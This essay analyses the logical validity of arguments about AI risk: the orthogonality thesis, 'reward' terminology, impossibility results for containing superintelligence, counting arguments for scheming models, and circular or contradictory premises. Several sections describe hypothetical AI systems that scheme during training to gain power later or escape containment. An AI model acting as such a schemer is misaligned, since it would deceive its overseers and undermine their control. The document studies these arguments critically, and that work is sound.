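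Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have some motivation to avoid it. Dung reads this view, which seems to conflict with his position, as a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, these philosophers would say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. This dispute is about the use of a word, and settling it would not change what the machine does.

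People seem to revise even their deepest goals. Dung replies that our real final goals may be more like the drives to eat and breathe, which we don't revise, or that AI systems may differ from us. In reinforcement learning, which scores a system's behaviour and strengthens whatever scores well, designers can pair almost any scoring rule with a highly capable system. Some video-game systems, for example, have learned to move in circles indefinitely because that collected points. Dung leaves open whether training on just any scoring rule could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

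Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to protect its goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against separating intelligence from values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Neither objection depends on a word with two meanings. Nor does the version of the separation thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which claims only that being very good at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee any particular final goals.

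### Logic or a premise?

Müller and Cannon also invited criticism of their paper online. One reader pointed out that humans have general intelligence yet pursue goals as different as proving Fermat's last theorem and exterminating whole peoples. Another asked them to imagine that the lives of everyone they loved depended on winning a game of Go inside a simulation. They could follow nearly every thought on the "inaccessible" list and would still do whatever it took to win. Müller and Cannon answered that, on their interpretation, the orthogonality thesis means that a system can't consider such thoughts at all. A reader replied that, under the thesis, agents can consider anything they like but need not be motivated by it.

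They conceded that the argument may not need the claim that superintelligent AI *would* be out of control, since many people who worry about it say only that it *could* be. When told that people revise their intermediate goals but never their ultimate ones, they acknowledged that they had no theory of how goals relate to one another, but they assumed that the results of reflection would not be random. Another reader objected that systematic reflection might still lead a system to the view that humans are evil.

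Their restatement of the argument, with the added premise from the table, is valid because it uses modus ponens. They then objected to a premise by asking whether one system could be general enough to be dangerous and still free to have any goal, and they concluded that the orthogonality thesis was doubtful.

The dispute is mostly about whether a general reasoner would revise its goals, and in what direction. Once someone has suggested that "intelligence" has two senses, a validity check can identify the premise needed to connect them, so the alleged equivocation is "caught with help". The check can't determine whether that premise is true, so that question is "not caught". Bostrom defends the premise in the works from which Müller and Cannon take the orthogonality thesis, arguing that intelligent agents will tend to protect their final goals from change. The argument contains a formal error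 under lenient coding, because Müller and Cannon called it invalid in print, but not under strict coding.

### "Goal-directed"

Katja Grace raises a similar doubt about the term "goal-directed" in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). In the argument she examines, the first claim is that superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed, and the second is that goal-directed superhuman systems will probably want outcomes about as bad for humans as an empty universe. The reasons given for the first claim are the commercial value of such systems, the effects of training, and "coherence arguments", according to which an agent with inconsistent preferences has reason to make them consistent.

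The second claim is most plausible for a utility maximiser, a system that always does whatever scores highest on a single measure of how good outcomes are. Almost any resource might help such a system, so it has a reason to acquire them all. But a business may need only a system that tends to produce a certain result in ordinary conditions. Grace imagines one built from a huge number of rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north", which together keep a house tidy. It would not look for strange new ways to make the house tidier, and none of its rules would lead it to improve itself.

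Ignoring probabilities, the inference is valid if "goal-directed" has the same symbol in both premises: superhuman systems are goal-directed, goal-directed superhuman systems want terrible outcomes, so superhuman systems want terrible outcomes. If the two uses get different symbols, there is a countermodel, and Grace describes one in some detail. In it, AI systems make films, direct traffic and try to raise Walmart's profits. They plan and forecast, but none of them builds nanotechnology to manipulate people's brains to help Walmart.

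The bridging premise is that systems useful enough to build will be close to utility maximisers, or will become so. Grace thinks coherence arguments broadly support this, but doubts that they guarantee it. For example, suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices the inconsistency and decides to value oranges and pears equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and pears equally, and prefers pears to apples. Companies also have a reason to avoid building utility maximisers if these are as hard to use safely as the argument assumes.

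Using two symbols for the two senses is crude here, because Grace describes a range that runs from a thermostat to a system that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees, with humans somewhere in between. The important questions are how far various pressures will push AI systems along this range and how far is enough for disaster, and she treats both as empirical. The gap between the two senses is "caught with help". Grace presents it as one that somebody may be able to fill, which is a weaker charge than Müller and Cannon's.

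### "Reward" and other suggestive terms

*Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, lists about twenty terms that he thinks distort people's reasoning, including "agent", "optimal", "power-seeking" and "reward". In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that the training process uses to adjust the system, whereas in ordinary English it is something the recipient likes. Turner worries that people switch from the technical sense to the ordinary one and conclude that a system trained with rewards must want them.

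Drew McDermott's "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" told programmers not to call the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND", but to call it "G0034" and see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 understood anything. Formalizing an argument follows this advice automatically, because a prover attaches no meaning to names. For example, an argument might start from the premise that training changed a system according to some quantity Q and conclude that the system pursues Q. A prover will find a countermodel, which is a case where the premise is true and the conclusion is false. It might be a cleaning robot that scored a high Q whenever it tidied a room, and that now pursues tidy rooms rather than Q.

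But a translator who still has the word "reward" in mind may add, as background knowledge, the premise that agents want their rewards. The argument then becomes valid, and the check no longer catches the error. Software that uses a language model to fill in missing premises, like the systems of Lalwani and colleagues and of Ryu and colleagues, could easily add the same premise. The inference from "trained with rewards" to "wants rewards" is therefore "caught with help", and the help is mainly to keep that premise out or at least record it.

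Turner also wrote that the arguments for expecting an accidental AI catastrophe rest largely on "subtle word games". Several readers agreed that the terms are misleading but thought this claim went too far. One argument they discussed was the researcher Ajeya Cotra's, that AI systems trained by reinforcement learning may come to favour an uprising because it would maximise their reward. Turner thought her argument relied heavily on the word "reward". A reader answered that it would be just as good if "reward" were replaced with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". Such a substitution seems the right kind of test. If it works, the argument does not equivocate, and the remaining disagreement is about what systems learn from their training, which a validity check would not catch.

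Another reader urged people to criticise arguments rather than vocabulary. Someone who says "expectation" in a discussion of statistics means a weighted average, and shouldn't have to prove that they aren't attributing a mind to the machine. Turner replied that he generally objects only when he sees a mistake in reasoning, but that he sees such mistakes everywhere, and that he had probably lost about 3,000 hours of his life to word games.

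A third suggestion was to ask for a typical example of any ambiguous term and follow it through the argument. If someone says that unbounded optimisation "wants to take over the world", the example might be an AI system that wants to make as many left shoes as possible. A listener can then ask whether anything like current AI would want shoes in the relevant sense. This has much the same effect as giving each sense of the term its own symbol, and it needs no software.

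Turner told his critics that he hadn't meant the essay to support the remark about word games, and he left the remark out of his revised version, *Danger of Suggestive Terminology*. His general complaint doesn't fit any of the three classes, because a prover can't test a list of misleading words until someone points to an argument that depends on one of them.

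## From "some" to "all" and from "possible" to "likely"

Suppose a company gives every one of its AI systems another system to watch it. It doesn't follow that one system watches them all. Anyone who concludes that it does has confused the order of "every" and "some", which is a quantifier-scope error. If W(y, x) stands for "y watches x", the premise is

∀x ∃y W(y, x),

or "for every system, there is one that watches it", and the conclusion is

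∃y ∀x W(y, x),

or "there is one system that watches every system".

Two systems are enough for a countermodel. If a watches only b, and b watches only a, then each has a watcher but neither watches both. A program can find this by checking all 16 possible arrangements of four yes-or-no facts (whether a watches a, whether a watches b, and so on). The only other countermodel is the arrangement in which each system watches only itself. The search doesn't depend on what W means, so this error is "caught by form".

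The check depends on a correct translation into logic. "Some system watches every system" can mean that a single system watches all of them, or that each system is watched by some system, possibly a different one in each case. The translator has to decide which the author meant.

### No checker for every program

Critics have found this error in a well-known argument about superintelligence. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment is impossible in principle because of limits on what any computer can work out. The argument starts from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever.

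Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program D could. Someone could then write a second program, G, that reads any program's code and uses D to find out whether that program would stop when given its own code. If D outputs "stops", G runs forever, and if D outputs "runs forever", G stops. D is therefore wrong about what G does when given its own code, so D can't exist.

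In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. His theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its number of lines.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the same reasoning to harm. For any program T and input I, they build a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then runs a routine that harms people. The new program does harm if and only if T stops on I. A checker that could tell, for every program, whether it is harmful would therefore also solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

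This theorem is easy to overinterpret. Let p be a program and its input, and let Right(V, p) mean that checker V gives the correct verdict on p.

| Claim | In symbols | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No checker is right about every program | ¬∃V ∀p Right(V, p) | Proved |
| Some program defeats every checker | ∃p ∀V ¬Right(V, p) | False |

The second claim is false for a trivial reason. One possible checker always answers "harmful" and another always answers "safe", so one of the two is right about any given program. Neither is useful, since we wouldn't know which to trust, but they show that the second claim doesn't follow from the first.

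An engineer wants a proof that one particular program is safe, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. It does imply that any fixed proof system will fail to prove some safe programs safe. But those programs vary from system to system, and the theorem doesn't imply that the engineer's program is among them.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge made this objection soon after the paper appeared. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, which is easy to predict. It also compares the paper's theorem to the fact that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, even though many individual statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, can be proved.

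Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the theorem and describe how to build systems that it doesn't affect. They assume that someone has written a judge, a program that decides whether a given output is acceptable. No procedure can determine for every AI model whether all its outputs would pass. But if a system runs the judge on each output and replaces any rejected output with one the judge accepts, everything it produces will pass.

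This works only if the model always finishes, because otherwise there is no output to judge. An ordinary feed-forward neural network always finishes because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic. A language model running in a loop as an agent might not finish, so Melo and colleagues would add a counter that ends the run after a set number of steps. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge.

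### A superintelligence that can run any program

A validity check would catch a direct move from "no checker works for every program" to "no checker works for a superintelligence". Alfonseca and colleagues knew about this gap. They write that the halting problem doesn't make every program unpredictable, and that their result rules out only a single algorithm for all cases. Neither remark accompanies the theorem in the preprint that Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) posted under the same title. Both versions fill the gap by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

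Let s be the superintelligence, and suppose that for every program p there is an input that makes s do whatever p does, and that a computer can work out which input that is. If some checker were right about s on every input, we could check any program by finding the matching input and using the checker to determine whether s would do harm on it. By the theorem, no checker can do this for all programs, so no checker is right about s on every input. This argument is valid, and its conclusion is about a particular system because it covers all inputs to one program rather than all programs.

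The assumption as worded is slightly too weak to support the argument. It requires that the superintelligence *be able* to simulate any program, and that the language it is written in contain an operation that harms people. A system could meet both conditions by running every program inside a sealed sandbox and never using the harmful operation, and would be easy to prove harmless. A literal translation into logic would therefore have a countermodel. Alfonseca and colleagues clearly mean something stronger, since their superintelligence acts on the world according to its program's output, and the argument is valid on that reading.

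The disagreement is then about the assumption. CSER grants that it was added to meet the objection, but replies that engineers could design an AI system not to run arbitrary programs. CSER points out that a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any computation, but what people actually compute follows some logic. Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued against this solution, on the grounds that verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a machine that helps with epidemics, poverty or climate change has to take in the state of the world.

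That seems a good reason to expect a superintelligence to be flexible, but a weak reason to think that nobody could prove anything important about it. Engineers have verified an operating system, an example CSER mentions, even though operating systems run whatever their users install. They can prove what the operating system will allow without predicting what each installed program will do.

The 2021 paper also defines containment strictly. A machine is containable only if some control strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A gate that blocks every action it can't confirm is harmless would fail this definition because it would stop some harmless actions. The theorem doesn't rule out such a gate, which would still protect people.

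According to CSER, many popular summaries presented the paper as showing that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. If a summary supports that claim with the theorem alone, the error is "caught by form". The paper's own argument has a disputed premise and is "not caught". It has no formal error under strict coding, because the text states the bridging premise, but it has one under lenient coding, because CSER objected in print that the theorem covers arbitrary programs and not particular ones.

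### Two impossibility papers from 2026

Two more recent papers build on the same theorems. The title of Pérez-Acle (2026), *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, puts the quantifiers in the right order. In the paper, a hypothetical gatekeeper reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. A rulebook here is a finite set of rules in which every approval comes with evidence that a machine can check.

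For any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the rulebook never approves. The program searches for evidence by which the rulebook would approve it. If it finds any, it performs a forbidden action, and otherwise it does nothing. If the rulebook approved this program, the search would succeed and the program would be unsafe. The rulebook therefore never approves it, the search never succeeds, and the program is safe because it never acts.

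We could add this program to the rulebook by hand, and the longer rulebook would still be correct, but we could then use it to build another safe program that it misses. So every rulebook misses some safe program, but they don't all miss the same one.

Pérez-Acle states that the theorems don't show that deployed agents fail or that gatekeeping is hopeless. In simulations on 2.2 million random programs, the obstacle rarely arose. It came mainly from programs built to defeat the checker. The paper also describes what a gatekeeper might achieve instead, a checkable list containing everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse.

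*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) is less consistent. Its main theorem is that no universal procedure can certify the safety of "a highly expressive AGI" infallibly, completely and in a reasonable time. According to the paper, exhaustive search can still certify one fixed, finite system at one moment. But the introduction claims that if a system is expressive enough to count as AGI, no algorithm can certify its safety. This is a claim about each system separately, and the theorems on arbitrary programs don't imply it.

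The same slip affects one of the paper's formal results. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every system whether a self-modification will preserve its safety status. The paper then concludes, as a corollary, that only a system whose behaviour eventually stops changing can have lasting certification.

This doesn't follow, as a toy example shows. In this example, a system is safe if it answers every input with a positive whole number. At each modification, the new version computes the old version's answer to the input 0. If that answer is odd, the new version adds 2 to all the old answers. If it is even, the new version never answers anything. A system that starts by answering 1 to everything will then answer 3 to everything, then 5, and so on. Its behaviour changes with every modification, and we can easily prove that it stays safe.

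The example meets the theorem's conditions, which require the modification to make at least one safe system unsafe. The modification does this to a system that starts by answering 2. The theorem still holds, because no algorithm can determine what the modification would do to every possible system.

The proof of the corollary doesn't use the premise that a truly general system might turn into anything. Gumbau Mezquita could offer that premise in reply, since a system that only counts upwards in twos is not generally intelligent. But the error in the proof is still "caught by form" and counts as a formal error under strict coding.

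Gumbau Mezquita also argues that Melo and colleagues' approach fails because a guarantee has to cover every finite configuration that a self-modifying system might reach. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can even list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. This is a fair objection to a universal checker for finite machines, but Melo and colleagues propose only to build particular systems out of parts with known properties, and the designer could choose parts that restrict how the system changes.

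### From "could" to "will probably"

A similar mistake is to infer that something is likely because it is possible. The orthogonality thesis, for example, is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. *Counting arguments and AI*, an online essay, calls the thesis inoffensive in its basic form. But it also quotes the forecast from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth, and traces that forecast to interpretations of the thesis.

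Let H mean "the first superintelligence will have a harmful goal". The bare step goes from

◇H to P(H) > ½,

that is, from "H is possible" to "H is more likely than not". For a countermodel, suppose that there are two possible outcomes, a harmful goal with a probability of 1% and a harmless one with a probability of 99%. Then H is possible but unlikely. In a logic that can express both claims, a check would find such a case, so the bare step is "caught by form".

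The step would still be invalid if "orthogonal" meant "uncorrelated". Harmful goals would then be as common among highly intelligent systems as among less intelligent ones, but they might be rare among both.

The argument that Müller and Cannon reconstructed doesn't need this step, because it concludes only that there is a risk. An author who wants to predict a harmful goal needs a premise about probability. One way to get it is to count. If there are N possible goals, all equally likely, and m of them are harmless, then

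P(H) = 1 − m/N.

If a thousand out of a million goals are harmless and all are equally likely, the chance of a harmful one is 99.9%. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves open how to count goals and why they should be equally likely.

### Counting schemers

The counting argument that has drawn the most criticism is about scheming. A schemer is an AI model that performs well in training because it wants power later, which it would use for goals of its own. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) sets out the argument in four steps:

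1. Models that aren't schemers need fairly specific goals to score well in training.
2. Schemers can have a very wide range of goals and still score well.
3. So there are "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A non-schemer has to want gold coins, something closely correlated with them in training, or the reward itself. A schemer could want as many paperclips, staples or happy people as possible, since any of these goals could give it a reason to collect coins for now.

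Carlsmith calls this the "strict" counting argument and doubts the last step. The most natural way to justify it is to assume that training is equally likely to select any of the high-scoring models. But training might favour one whole class over another. Similarly, if Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we also need to know whether he prefers Mexican food before we guess where he ate.

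Counting arguments can also ignore how strongly a process selects, and strong selection can quickly overcome a huge imbalance in numbers. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, but factories still build working cars. Carlsmith gives a hypothetical example with 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of training can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps can offset that ratio, and a large training run might have more than a million steps.

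Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, which says that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some reason to think training avoids them. Carlsmith admits that this argument is unprincipled but still finds it persuasive.

Belrose and Pope (2024) respond with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A neural network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that memorizes its training examples can do almost anything on other inputs. There are therefore "more" networks that memorize, so we should expect training to produce one. Yet trained networks usually generalize. In one experiment, researchers trained networks to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Nearly all functions that fit those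 992 examples get most other sums wrong, but the trained networks generalized to new sums.

Networks can represent the bad functions, as Belrose and Pope show with another experiment. Researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on everything else. Many such networks existed close to the good ones, but ordinary training avoided them.

The parody is an effective criticism because its premises are true and its conclusion is false, which even Massey accepted as proof of invalidity. Strictly, this proves only that the parody is invalid. A defender of the original argument can also point to the words "other things equal" and say that other things were not equal for memorization. But the defender then has to explain why they would be equal for scheming.

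### Equal chances of what?

Belrose and Pope trace both arguments to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule is flawed because its answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. For example, if we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", any event gets a 50% chance.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a straight line drawn at random between two points on a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. If we choose the two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. If we choose a random point on a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is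 1/4. Each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely, and nothing in the question determines which method to use.

A reader objected that almost every way of measuring the space of goals gives friendly ones a tiny share. The essay's author replied that this is a counting argument about counting arguments, and gave the example of DNA. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs. This doesn't mean that intelligent animals probably lack legs, because evolution doesn't pick DNA sequences at random. The author still thinks counting gives some evidence, but less the further the counting method is from how people train AI systems.

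Other defenders weight the possible goals or functions by simplicity instead of treating them as equally likely. If we choose a program by tossing a coin for each bit, and the program needs only k bits, then every longer string that begins with those bits does the same thing, so the chance of getting that program is 2⁻ᵏ. A 50-bit program is therefore 2⁵⁰ times as likely as a 100-bit one. A rule for addition is much shorter than a list of 992 memorized answers, so this weighting correctly predicts that networks will generalize. Several commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay defended the counting argument in this form, and some held that most goals remain harmful under any reasonable weighting.

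Another commenter asked what the counting adds if the weights determine the conclusion. That seems the right question, because the conclusion now depends on which goals are simple for a neural network and what else training favours. *Scheming AIs* estimates that representing a concept like honesty might take at most a millionth of a very large model's parameters, so a schemer would save very little by having a simpler goal. But reasoning about whether to scheme might use about a thousandth of the model's computation. On these figures, the training pressure against schemers would be stronger than the pressure for them, though Carlsmith stresses that this is a toy calculation.

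Experiments can help here. The same commenter described one in which researchers trained a system to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to go right instead. When the researchers moved the coin in just a few per cent of the training games, the system learned to go for the coin. It did learn the wrong goal at first, as people who worry about AI would expect, but a small change in the data fixed this, even though countless other wrong goals would also have fitted the new data.

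Carlsmith replied that Belrose and Pope had left out arguments about the path that training takes. For example, a model might pick up a long-term goal early on because it happens to correlate with good performance, and only later realise that scheming would serve that goal. The number of goals that could lead to scheming doesn't determine how likely this is. Belrose and Pope had put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their objection to the principle of indifference can't support an estimate that low, because rejecting a bad reason to expect schemers doesn't make schemers unlikely. They do offer separate evidence about what training favours, but only briefly.

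A prover would find a countermodel to the strict argument as listed, in which high-scoring schemers outnumber other high-scoring models but training still produces a non-schemer. The argument becomes valid if we add the premise that every high-scoring model is equally likely and read "expect" as "think more likely than not". There is no formal error under strict coding, because Carlsmith states that premise, but there is one under lenient coding, because Belrose and Pope deny in print that the conclusion follows. A validity check doesn't test whether the premise is true, so that question is coded "not caught".

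The hazy argument is also "not caught", since "take the possibility seriously" is too vague for a prover to test. Belrose and Pope think their parody also defeats this version, because there are lots of ways to memorize too. But it was reasonable to take memorization seriously before the evidence came in, and many researchers did until they saw what trained networks do.

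## Circular arguments and contradictory premises

A circular argument includes its conclusion among its premises. This is the opposite of the fault critics find in the counting arguments, where they say the conclusion goes beyond the premises. The simplest circular argument, "P, therefore P", passes a validity check because P can't be true as a premise and false as the conclusion.

Circular arguments rarely repeat the conclusion word for word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from Whately, which argues that unlimited freedom of speech benefits the state because it is in the community's interest for everyone to be free to express their opinions. If the person translating this into formal logic notices that the two claims mean the same thing and uses one symbol for both, the prover finds a proof, and a simple search finds the conclusion among the premises. If the translator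 uses two symbols, the prover finds a countermodel, and the argument looks like an ordinary non sequitur.

### Loops of support

A circular argument can also have several steps. In an example from Descartes, people believe the Bible because it is the word of God, and believe in God because the Bible says he exists. A program can find such a loop if someone first draws the argument as a diagram, with an arrow from each claim to the claim it supports. The program follows the arrows and reports any path that returns to its starting claim.

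Some circular arguments fail a plain validity check. Rushby (2020), in *A Mechanically Assisted Examination of Vacuity and Question Begging*, discusses an example from the philosopher Douglas Walton. Smith needs a credit reference and says that a friend will vouch for him. When the bank manager asks how anyone can know that the friend is trustworthy, Smith vouches for the friend. The formal premises are that anyone a trustworthy person vouches for is trustworthy, that the friend vouches for Smith, and that Smith vouches for the friend. It doesn't follow that Smith is trustworthy, because all three premises can be true when neither man is. If we add the premise that the friend is trustworthy, the argument becomes valid. The circularity is then in the reasons for believing that premise, which aren't part of the prover's input.

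### A test for hidden conclusions

Rushby also proposes a test that a prover can run. Let C be the conclusion, Q the premise under suspicion and R the remaining premises. In the strict sense, Q begs the question if

R ⊢ (C ↔ Q),

which means that R proves C and Q to be equivalent. Anyone who has accepted the other premises then has to accept or reject Q and the conclusion together.

Rushby applied the test to versions of Anselm's eleventh-century argument for the existence of God. In simplified form, the argument's first premise is that we can conceive of something than which nothing is greater, and its second is that anything that doesn't exist in reality is not the greatest. It concludes that the greatest thing exists in reality. The second premise is equivalent to "if a thing is the greatest, it exists in reality", which leads directly from the first premise to the conclusion. Rushby thinks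 the original wording hides this. When a premise passes the strict test, he looks for a small, plausible extra assumption that would make it fail, or checks whether the premise supplies exactly what an otherwise routine proof lacks at its last step.

However, the test flags too many premises. In the two-premise argument from Cappelen and colleagues, one premise is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the other is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Given the first premise, the second is equivalent to the conclusion that they will destroy humanity, so it begs the question by the strict test. So does the "if" premise in every other use of modus ponens. Yet someone might believe the second premise because of evidence about how AI systems acquire goals, without having started from the conclusion. Rushby accepts that the test only finds candidates and that people have to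 judge them. He would excuse a premise that its author proposed for independent reasons, but not one worked out backwards from the conclusion.

### What makes an argument question-begging

Any test of this kind faces a general difficulty, which is that the conclusion of a valid argument is always in some sense contained in the premises. Ebert, in *Question-Begging Arguments as Ones That Do Not Extend Knowledge*, proves this for arguments in propositional logic, which uses only simple letters and connectives such as "and" and "if". Every valid argument there is equivalent to one that has its conclusion openly among its premises. For the argument about powerful AI,

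P ∧ (P → D) is equivalent to P ∧ D,

so the premises together amount to "AI systems will become extremely powerful and will destroy humanity". A test that treats equivalent arguments alike must therefore condemn every valid argument or let the openly circular ones pass.

One response, from the philosopher John A. Barker, is that an argument begs the question if a single premise is enough to imply the conclusion. Consider the premises "superintelligence will kill us or we will ban it" and "we will not ban it". Neither implies on its own that superintelligence will kill us, so the argument does not beg the question by Barker's definition. It would if the first premise were "superintelligence will kill us", even though the two pairs of premises are logically equivalent. Rushby finds this peculiar and thinks that both versions beg the question.

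The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong instead looks at how people use an argument. On his account, as Ritola (2009) explains in *Two Accounts of Begging the Question*, an argument begs the question if someone's belief in a premise depends on their belief in the conclusion, or on their reasons for the conclusion. For example, someone who has checked the municipal registers can argue without circularity that Jones is a man who has never married, so he is a bachelor. The same argument is circular if the speaker guessed from Jones's appearance that he was a bachelor, inferred that he had never married, and then forgot about the guess.

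Others, such as John Biro, locate the fault in the claims themselves. They say an argument begs the question if nobody could be justified in believing a premise without first being justified in believing the conclusion. Ritola thinks we need both accounts, partly because an argument nobody has thought of could still be circular. Some arguments of the form "P, therefore P" may not be circular at all, according to a 1991 analysis by Roy Sorensen that Louise Cummings draws on.

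Ebert offers a compromise based on an imagined reasoner with a basic grasp of logic. An argument begs the question if knowing its premises would already give this reasoner a good reason to believe its conclusion, because the argument is then no use for extending knowledge. Every single-step use of modus ponens also fails this standard, but Ebert suggests a change that would allow long chains of such steps to pass, because people can know all the steps without having put them together. That seems right for an argument like Carlsmith's, because someone may have believed each of its six claims about power-seeking AI for years without asking what they imply together.

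A prover has no access to anyone's reasons for believing a premise, so circularity counts as "caught with help". On Sinnott-Armstrong's account, that help must include some knowledge of how the author came to believe the premise.

### Definitions that settle the conclusion

A definition can settle a conclusion in much the same way as a premise that repeats it. People who worry about AI often say that a superintelligence would get what it wants. Suppose they define a superintelligence as a system that achieves every goal it has:

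Super(x) means ∀g (Goal(x, g) → Achieves(x, g)).

"Every superintelligence gets what it wants" is then true by definition. A prover can derive it without any premises, and it gives us no information about any actual machine. To conclude that a particular system s will get what it wants, the author needs the premise Super(s), that s is a superintelligence in this sense. This premise is a very large empirical claim, since it implies that s will win every conflict with people over its goals.

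Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. Such an intellect might still be stopped, just as a chess program far better than any human can lose a game that it starts without most of its pieces. An author who uses this definition therefore needs a further premise, that a system so much better than people at thinking could overcome whatever they put in its way. People can argue about that premise with evidence, for example about how much a good planner can do without money or allies. An author who gives evidence for superintelligence in Bostrom's sense and then relies on the stronger definition, which already includes that premise, is equivocating.

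Optimists can also build a conclusion into a definition. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to reconstruct the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. In one reconstruction, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that making AI systems better means making them more useful and more controllable, which makes them safe, just as a better turbojet is a safer one. If "better" partly means "more controllable", then better systems are easier to control by definition. The important question is whether companies will build systems that are better in that sense.

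In the same collection, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that permanent control of superintelligence is like a perpetual motion machine, which is impossible. The comparison proves nothing unless we already think that permanent control is impossible too. But Yampolskiy also gives separate reasons, for example that formal verification can never reach complete certainty, so his argument doesn't depend on the comparison. Koçak and colleagues don't accuse either speaker of circularity or assess whether the arguments are sound.

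Published charges of circularity seem rare on both sides of the debate. Müller and Cannon, Grace, CSER, and Belrose and Pope all criticise arguments for AI risk, but none makes circularity the main objection. Among writers concerned about AI risk, the clearest example is Häggström's admission that assuming stable goals makes his reasoning slightly circular.

On the other side, Richard Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* discusses an AI system that has the goal of making people happy and puts them all on a dopamine drip, and dismisses such scenarios as extremely implausible. Some readers saw a "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone protects a claim by redefining a word. They suspected that "superintelligence" now meant "something too smart to make that mistake". Loosemore replied that someone who denies that a sea slug bit off a swimmer's leg is not redefining "sea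 slug", because there are good reasons to think no sea slug could do it. This defence is fair if the reasons don't come from the definition.

Both charges are "caught with help", since a reader has to identify what the disputed assumption or definition already contains. Neither is a formal error under strict or lenient coding, because a circular argument's conclusion follows from its premises.

### Contradictory premises

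An argument with contradictory premises also passes a validity check. If the premises can't all be true, there is no case in which they are all true and the conclusion is false, so every conclusion follows. For example, given the premises "the system is connected to the internet" and "the system is not connected to the internet", a prover can derive both that humanity will die out and that it will survive.

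Software can test separately for contradictory premises. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check for machine-written mathematical proofs that replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it didn't depend on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. A theorem about the zeros of certain functions prompted the check. Its formal version had seemed faithful to the original when translated back, but its assumptions about the order and completeness of the list of zeros contradicted each other.

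Provers have also found contradictions in philosophy. In 1970 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote down axioms from which he derived the existence of God. According to *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026), a computer-assisted study presented in 2016 found these axioms inconsistent. Slightly different versions of the argument don't have this problem. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo (2013) formalized one such version in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence*. They confirmed its consistency with a model finder, a program that searches for a case in which all the premises are true.

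A case in which all the premises are true proves that they don't contradict each other, even if it doesn't resemble anything the author had in mind. Rushby reports one for Anselm's premises in which the thing that nothing is greater than is the number zero.

Contradictory premises count as "caught with help" because the validity check returns a proof and only the added test reveals the contradiction. Once someone has translated the premises, though, that test needs no human judgement.

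### Brilliant and blindly literal

The investor Marc Andreessen has accused people who worry about AI of contradicting themselves. In the reconstruction by Koçak and colleagues, he says they imagine AI systems capable enough to destroy the world, yet so limited that code bugs or blind rule-following would derail them. The language models added the unstated premise that a contradictory argument can't be a sound scientific claim. The reconstruction combines this with the charge that the arguments for AI risk are unfalsifiable, and concludes that those arguments are unfounded speculation.

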